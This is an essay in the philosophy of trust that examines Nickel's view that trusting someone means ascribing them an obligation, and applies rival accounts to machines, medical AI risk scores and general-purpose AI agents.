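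They add that when a norm obliges someone to act, others may trust them to do it without evidence about them in particular, unless there is reason for doubt. Part of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive offer, but responders tend to reject lopsided ones, and proposers usually offer something closer to a 60/40 split. Norms can evidently lead people to act against their own financial interest, although in the highest-stakes condition of one experiment only one responder in 24 rejected the offer.

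Simion and Willard-Kyle don't cite Nickel, but their argument would help him account for the pedestrian who trusts unknown drivers to stop. The traffic rule gives drivers an obligation that she can ascribe to them, and it gives her a ground for trusting them.

### A kindness nobody owes

Suppose Tom and Mira have become friends, and he leaves a pan of soup on her stove whenever she flies home late. She has never asked him to, he has never said he will, and she doesn't think he owes it to her. Tonight she skips the meal on the plane. Does she trust him to leave the soup?

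Nickel's theory requires him to deny that we can trust people to do what we think is "optional or supererogatory" (beyond the call of duty), and he did so in his 2007 paper, as Pope quotes it. He thought that when we speak of trusting someone to be kind in this way, we really mean that we rely on them.

Most of the rival accounts handle the case no better. Hawley would find no commitment unless several years of providing soup amount to an implicit one, in which case Tom does owe Mira the soup. Tallant could say that there ought to be soup, but only in the sense in which the ladder ought to hold. On Simion and Willard-Kyle's definition, Tom can be at most trivially trustworthy about soup, because he has no obligation to fulfil. They leave open whether Mira could still be justified in trusting him, or only in relying on him. Faulkner can say that she could be justified in trusting him, but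 only if she expects Tom to know that she is counting on the soup and to act because of it. She can't sensibly expect that if he has no idea that she skipped her meal.

*Demoralising Trust* explicitly argues against Nickel with a case of this kind, in which two people are organising a conference. One trusts her colleague to do a *good* job, with thoughtful introductions and real interest in the speakers, which is more than his duty requires. Nickel could answer that she wouldn't trust her colleague if she thought him indifferent to his duties. That may be true, but Nickel's thesis is that she must ascribe to him an obligation to do the very thing she trusts him to do.

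The paper, like the Stanford Encyclopedia, reads a moral motive into Nickel's thesis. He can dismiss any objection that depends on that reading, but he still has to answer the objection about acts that people aren't obligated to do.

O'Neil suggests in *Betraying Trust* that trust may create the missing obligation. If Tom knows that Mira is going hungry because she is counting on his soup, and he lets her, he may well owe her the soup. But then the soup is no longer an unowed kindness, and the suggestion doesn't help when Tom doesn't know that she is counting on him. *Demoralising Trust* warns that if trusting people were enough to obligate them, trust would be a kind of coercive power.

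Nickel's answer about the soup has some merit. Hawley, whom Pope quotes, was happy for her husband to predict that she would cook dinner, but didn't want him "to be poised to resent me if I don't". Tom might feel the same way, since the soup would no longer be a gift if he learned that Mira would blame him for not making it.

Nickel's answer is harder to accept for friendship itself. In the main example in *Demoralising Trust*, Andrea returns from a year abroad to find that her close friend Ben no longer shares her interests or laughs at her jokes. He withdraws as kindly as he can, and the friendship ends. Ben may have owed Andrea his time and care while they were friends, but he never owed it to her to remain her friend, and she has no grounds for blaming him. She had still trusted him to stay, and the disappointment can hurt as much as betrayal. Nickel would have to say that Andrea only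 relied on Ben, as Kant's neighbours relied on his walks to set their clocks.

On the paper's alternative account, a trusting person expects the other to be moved by a commitment, which can simply be an attachment to a person, a project or a value. Andrea expected Ben to be moved by his attachment to their friendship, and Mira can expect Tom to be moved by his attachment to his soup. But the paper accepts that Kant's neighbours would also trust him if they relied on his regularity because they thought he valued routine. By that standard, Mira would also trust the woman across the road if she relied on her because she thought the woman cared about strays, although Mira would still have no complaint if the woman took a night off.

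## Can a machine be trusted if it cannot have obligations?

Suppose Mira stops asking her neighbours and buys an automatic cat feeder. If it jams while she is away, the cat goes hungry, just as it would if Tom forgot. People readily say they trust a machine like this, but a feeder can't have obligations, and it makes no sense to blame one.

The Obligation-Ascription Thesis doesn't quite rule out trust in a feeder, since Mira could wrongly think the feeder was obligated to feed the cat. But she almost certainly doesn't think this, so her attitude to the feeder must differ from her attitude to Tom. Her attitude to the feeder may be only reliance, or it may be another kind of trust.

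Jones and Holton thought that we can rely on machines but not trust them. Nickel quotes Jones's remark that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery", because we can only trust things that have wills. She called her old car reliable, but not trustworthy. Holton used machines to show what is special about trust. When a machine lets us down we are disappointed, but when a person we trust does, we feel betrayed.

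Nickel first answered this question in 2010, when he, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes compared philosophers' accounts of trust with the engineer's notion of reliability. Some accounts treat trust purely as a rational choice, and trusting a machine in that sense is no different in principle from judging it reliable. Others attribute a particular motive to the trusted party. The three philosophers concluded that these accounts don't straightforwardly apply even to the most promising candidates, such as intelligent systems that interact with their users. They also concluded that any notion of trustworthiness that did fit technology would have to differ greatly from the one we apply to people.

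### What a car is supposed to do

In *Trust in Technological Systems*, Nickel proposed a notion of trust that he called the Entitlement Account. On this account, a person who trusts something is willing to rely on its performance for the sake of something they value. They are also committed to the claims that the performance is likely enough, compared with the alternatives, to be worth relying on, and that they are entitled to rely on it.

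Nickel uses "entitled" in an unusual sense, to mean that the feeder is *supposed* to work, usually because that is what it is for. It doesn't mean that Mira has good evidence that the feeder will work, or that somebody owes her a working one. If it jams, she may also claim that the manufacturer should compensate her or that the designer is to blame, but her entitlement doesn't depend on those claims.

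Two examples involving coins show what the second condition adds. Someone who bets on heads has no grounds for anger at the coin when it lands tails, however much money they bet, but anger is reasonable when a good coin fails to register in a vending machine. The stakes can't explain the difference, because the gambler also had something at stake in how a coin behaved. Better odds can't explain it either, since a bent coin that usually landed heads would still not be *supposed* to land heads.

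Anger at an object doesn't prove much by itself, since people also swear at doors after walking into them. Nickel claims only that people have this attitude and that it makes sense. Still, a jammed feeder, unlike the door, has fallen short of a standard that applies to it.

Nickel thinks that trust in a machine can't be fully explained as trust in whoever made it. Many people would explain it that way, and Pitt (2010), in *It's not about technology*, held that trusting technology comes down to trusting particular people to do particular things. Nickel argues from the principle that you can trust something to perform in a certain way only if you could rely on it to perform in that way. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees built a car with an ignition that fires, but that is a different performance from firing it. So he doesn't trust them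 to fire the ignition, and if he trusts anything to do it, he trusts the car.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out that a driver could trust Honda's employees to have built the car properly, which they are obligated to do, and merely rely on the car for the rest. People feel let down by their car even when they think nobody at Honda did anything wrong, which is better evidence that they have a separate attitude toward the car.

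### Waiting for the phone to ring

Nickel meant the notion of entitlement to cover more than machines. A baker who makes dough in the evening feels entitled to rely on her own memory to finish the job the next afternoon. Nickel takes another example from the philosopher David Lewis. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes, and residents developed a convention that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. If you are the one waiting, you are entitled to rely on the caller to ring back, even if your brother took the call and had to leave, and you were only standing near the phone.

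According to Nickel, nobody in these examples has a duty to perform. If the phone doesn't ring, you may be irritated with the caller, but blaming them or feeling betrayed would be inappropriate.

This is awkward for the 2007 thesis because the caller is a person. If you trust the caller to ring back, one person can trust another to do something without ascribing an obligation to do it. Nickel could say that you only rely on the caller, as he said about kindnesses that nobody owes. But you are willing to rely on the caller, you think it worth doing, and you feel entitled to it. If that isn't enough for trust in the caller, it is hard to see why it should be enough for trust in a car.

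Nickel could limit the thesis to ordinary trust between people and treat the phone call as something else. When he introduces the example, he lists trust in artifacts, institutions and oneself, but not trust in other people. Or he could accept that the caller does have a duty. A caller who knows the convention and leaves you sitting by the phone has been a little rude, and a little blame may be appropriate. This is probably the best defence of the thesis, but he would have to give up what he said about the example.

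### The case against trusting AI

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", and applied the word to the technology as well as to the people behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that calling the technology trustworthy is a mistake, at least for systems with specific, limited tasks. We can be confident in such a system, believe in its competence and be vulnerable to what it does, but Ryan thinks trust also requires the possibility of betrayal, and a trusted party who acts from goodwill or a normative commitment.

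In one imagined case, a robot chauffeur won't run a red light when its owner's wife needs to get to a hospital, and the owner feels let down. Ryan says the owner can be disappointed in the robot, but it can't have betrayed him, because its programming left it no choice.

Ryan also has a practical worry that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to excuse itself by saying that the car makes its own decisions.

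Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, reached a similar conclusion about medicine, partly by an argument about obligation. When a patient trusts a doctor to do something and the doctor knows it, the doctor normally acquires an obligation to do it. An AI system can't acquire obligations. If it gets a diagnosis wrong and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that trusting an AI system makes no more sense than trusting the sun to rise. This matters to him because doctors will have to defer to AI systems that become better than they are at diagnosis and treatment. Patients would then depend less on their doctors and more on systems they can't trust.

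Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, made three objections to Hatherley. One is that some accounts of trust do cover artificial agents. He cites Mark Coeckelbergh's, on which calling an artificial agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. Another is that even if AI can't be trustworthy, this hardly matters, because we mostly want accurate and consistent output from medical AI.

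Mainz's remaining objection is that trusting someone doesn't by itself create an obligation. In his example, Smith and his doctor, Jones, are both Jehovah's Witnesses. Smith will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter, and he refuses it. He trusts Jones not to tell his wife, an atheist, that a transfusion was possible. Jones welcomes this trust and says nothing, and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Jones was morally obliged to keep quiet. Many doctors would disagree, but they would probably appeal to confidentiality, which Jones owes his patients whether or not they trust him.

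This objection doesn't affect Nickel, whose 2007 thesis says only that the trusting person *ascribes* an obligation, not that trust *creates* one.

### Handing a question to a machine

In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) accepts that an AI system can't bear a moral obligation, but argues that a clinician can trust one without believing that it can. On his account, she trusts an AI application when she is disposed to give it discretionary authority over questions of practical importance, based on normative and predictive expectations of its performance. She doesn't trust it if she follows its advice only for lack of a better option, or if she expects it to work well but gives it no authority.

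Suppose a clinician has to decide which frail patients should get extra help to keep them from being readmitted to hospital. She used to decide from a few readily available facts and her own observations. Now the hospital has an application that uses patients' records to estimate each patient's chance of readmission within 30 days. It shows high and moderate risks in different colours, and she relies largely on those colours to decide.

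The application now answers a question that the clinician used to answer herself. In Nickel's words, it becomes "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation." The people who design and deploy it, whom he calls AI practitioners, bear that obligation. They must make sure that the application answers the question properly, without undercutting values such as fairness and patients' well-being. They owe this to the clinician because they invited her to hand over her authority and she did.

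Suppose the application puts a patient's risk of returning at 5 per cent, and he is back within a week. That alone gives her no grounds for complaint, since one in twenty such patients will return. But if the makers knew that its scores were too low for elderly patients and advertised it for them anyway, they have wronged her. They have also wronged the patient, but her complaint is separate from his.

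This answers Ryan's practical worry rather well. Talk of trust in the application doesn't excuse its makers from responsibility, because inviting that trust gives them a particular obligation to the clinician. It also answers Mainz's remark that we mostly care about reliability. Reliability may be the main reason to use the application, but it doesn't determine who owes what to whom when the application fails.

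Nickel makes a similar point against Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, who also defend trust in medical AI. On their "simple" notion of trust, once a physician has used a system often enough to know its error patterns, she trusts it when she relies on it without continuing to check. She needn't think the system is supposed to do anything. Nickel objects that this makes trust a matter of how she manages her own attention, so she has only herself to blame if it turns out badly. That is a bit harsh, since she could still sue a manufacturer that lied to her. But her complaint would be about the lie, and their notion of trust would not explain that complaint.

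The simple notion of trust may be enough for other purposes, such as teaching medical students when to double-check a machine. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a paper on clinicians' use of AI, grants that algorithms hold no commitments and uses Ferrario's simple notion to answer Hatherley.

The 2022 account is also in tension with one of Nickel's earlier examples. He had described saving a manuscript at the end of the day and feeling entitled to find the latest version on the hard drive, though he said nobody had a duty to provide it. But companies design word processors to save documents and sell them on that understanding. If the makers of a risk score have obligations to its users, the makers of the "save" button probably do too. The risk score takes over a judgement and the button doesn't, but that difference seems to affect only how much the makers owe.

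### Back to the makers?

Nickel leaves open whether trust in an AI application reduces to trust in AI practitioners. This would fit the 2007 thesis, because practitioners are people and can have obligations. The clinician could then ascribe to them an obligation to make sure that the application works, without having to ascribe one to the software.

He had already raised difficulties for this idea. In *Trust in engineering*, he described trust in engineers as indirect, because we deal with the bridge or the heart monitor and presume that unknown engineers took suitable care. People often discover whom they were trusting only after something fails. When a bridge under construction at Quebec collapsed in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, much of the blame fell on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper. But Nickel argued that if trust in automated systems were only indirect trust in engineers,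 it would be no different from trust in buses and bannisters. That account would also leave out users' direct reliance on the system's own performance.

Unlike a bannister, an AI application gives answers, and we can judge whether they are correct and relevant. A clinician who accepts a risk score relies on the application's authority, not that of engineers she has never met. Her opinions of the two can differ, since good engineers sometimes build bad software.

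Nickel's 2022 version of the reduction therefore keeps both. The clinician doesn't need to be acquainted with the practitioners, because she trusts them *through* the application, a little as a listener forms a view of a composer through the music without knowing the composer's name. Similarly, someone quarantined at home can come to trust whoever delivers the parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several.

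This picture is plausible, and it avoids the argument about the Honda, because the clinician relies on the application to estimate the risk and on the practitioners to make sure that it can. Nickel doesn't have to choose between the two versions, because he thinks a concept of trust should be judged by what it explains, and both versions explain why clinicians use the application as they do and why its makers owe them something.

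Patients are less prominent in this account than they should be. Nickel says practitioners owe them due care as well, but patients usually don't choose the software, and the institution they deal with is the hospital. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, cite a 2019 study of an algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate care to people with complex conditions. The algorithm referred Black patients at a considerably lower rate than white patients. De Proost and Pozzi extend Hawley's commitment account to institutions to ask whether a hospital deserves trust, although Hawley saw no need to distinguish trustworthiness from reliability in groups. A Black patient who distrusted such a hospital might have no view about its software or the people who wrote it.

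### How much authority to give

According to Nickel, before clinicians trust an application, they should ask what question they are giving it authority over, whether there are good reasons for doing so, whether those reasons are available to them, and whether the authority has proper limits.

The reasons needn't all be about accuracy. An application may make fewer mistakes than the clinician, save money, or lead doctors on a ward to treat similar patients alike. The third question matters because software can serve purposes its users don't know about. If managers secretly use the readmission scores to compare doctors' performance, and the doctors wouldn't approve, the doctors' trust is unsound even if every score is right. As for limits, people tend to follow automated advice even when their own judgement should warn them against it, and they can lose skills they stop practising.

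*Trust in engineering* applies a stricter test to the reasons on which a system operates. A user's trust is warranted only if she would recognise those reasons as relevant, and give them similar weight, if she knew and considered them. Nickel's example is software that filters job applications and ignores sex, age and name in order to be fair. A recruiter who thinks fairness requires affirmative action would reject that method, so her trust in the filter would not be warranted, however well it did what its designers intended.

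The filter and the readmission score each have a well-defined job. Suppose the recruiter gives an AI agent the whole task of filling a post, which takes it two weeks. It has to decide where to advertise, which references to chase and what to tell the people it turns down. She cannot say in advance which questions she is giving it authority over, because many of them will come up only along the way. This makes the agent more like Baier's babysitter with the purple paint than like the readmission score.

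It also becomes harder to say who has the obligation. The makers of a readmission score know what question it will answer and can test it on that question before they invite anyone's trust, but the makers of a general-purpose agent can't test it on every decision a recruiter might leave to it. They still owe her an agent that keeps within the limits she sets and doesn't mislead her about what it has done. But she chose the task and the limits, so she has obligations of her own to the applicants, who never agreed to let a machine decide anything.
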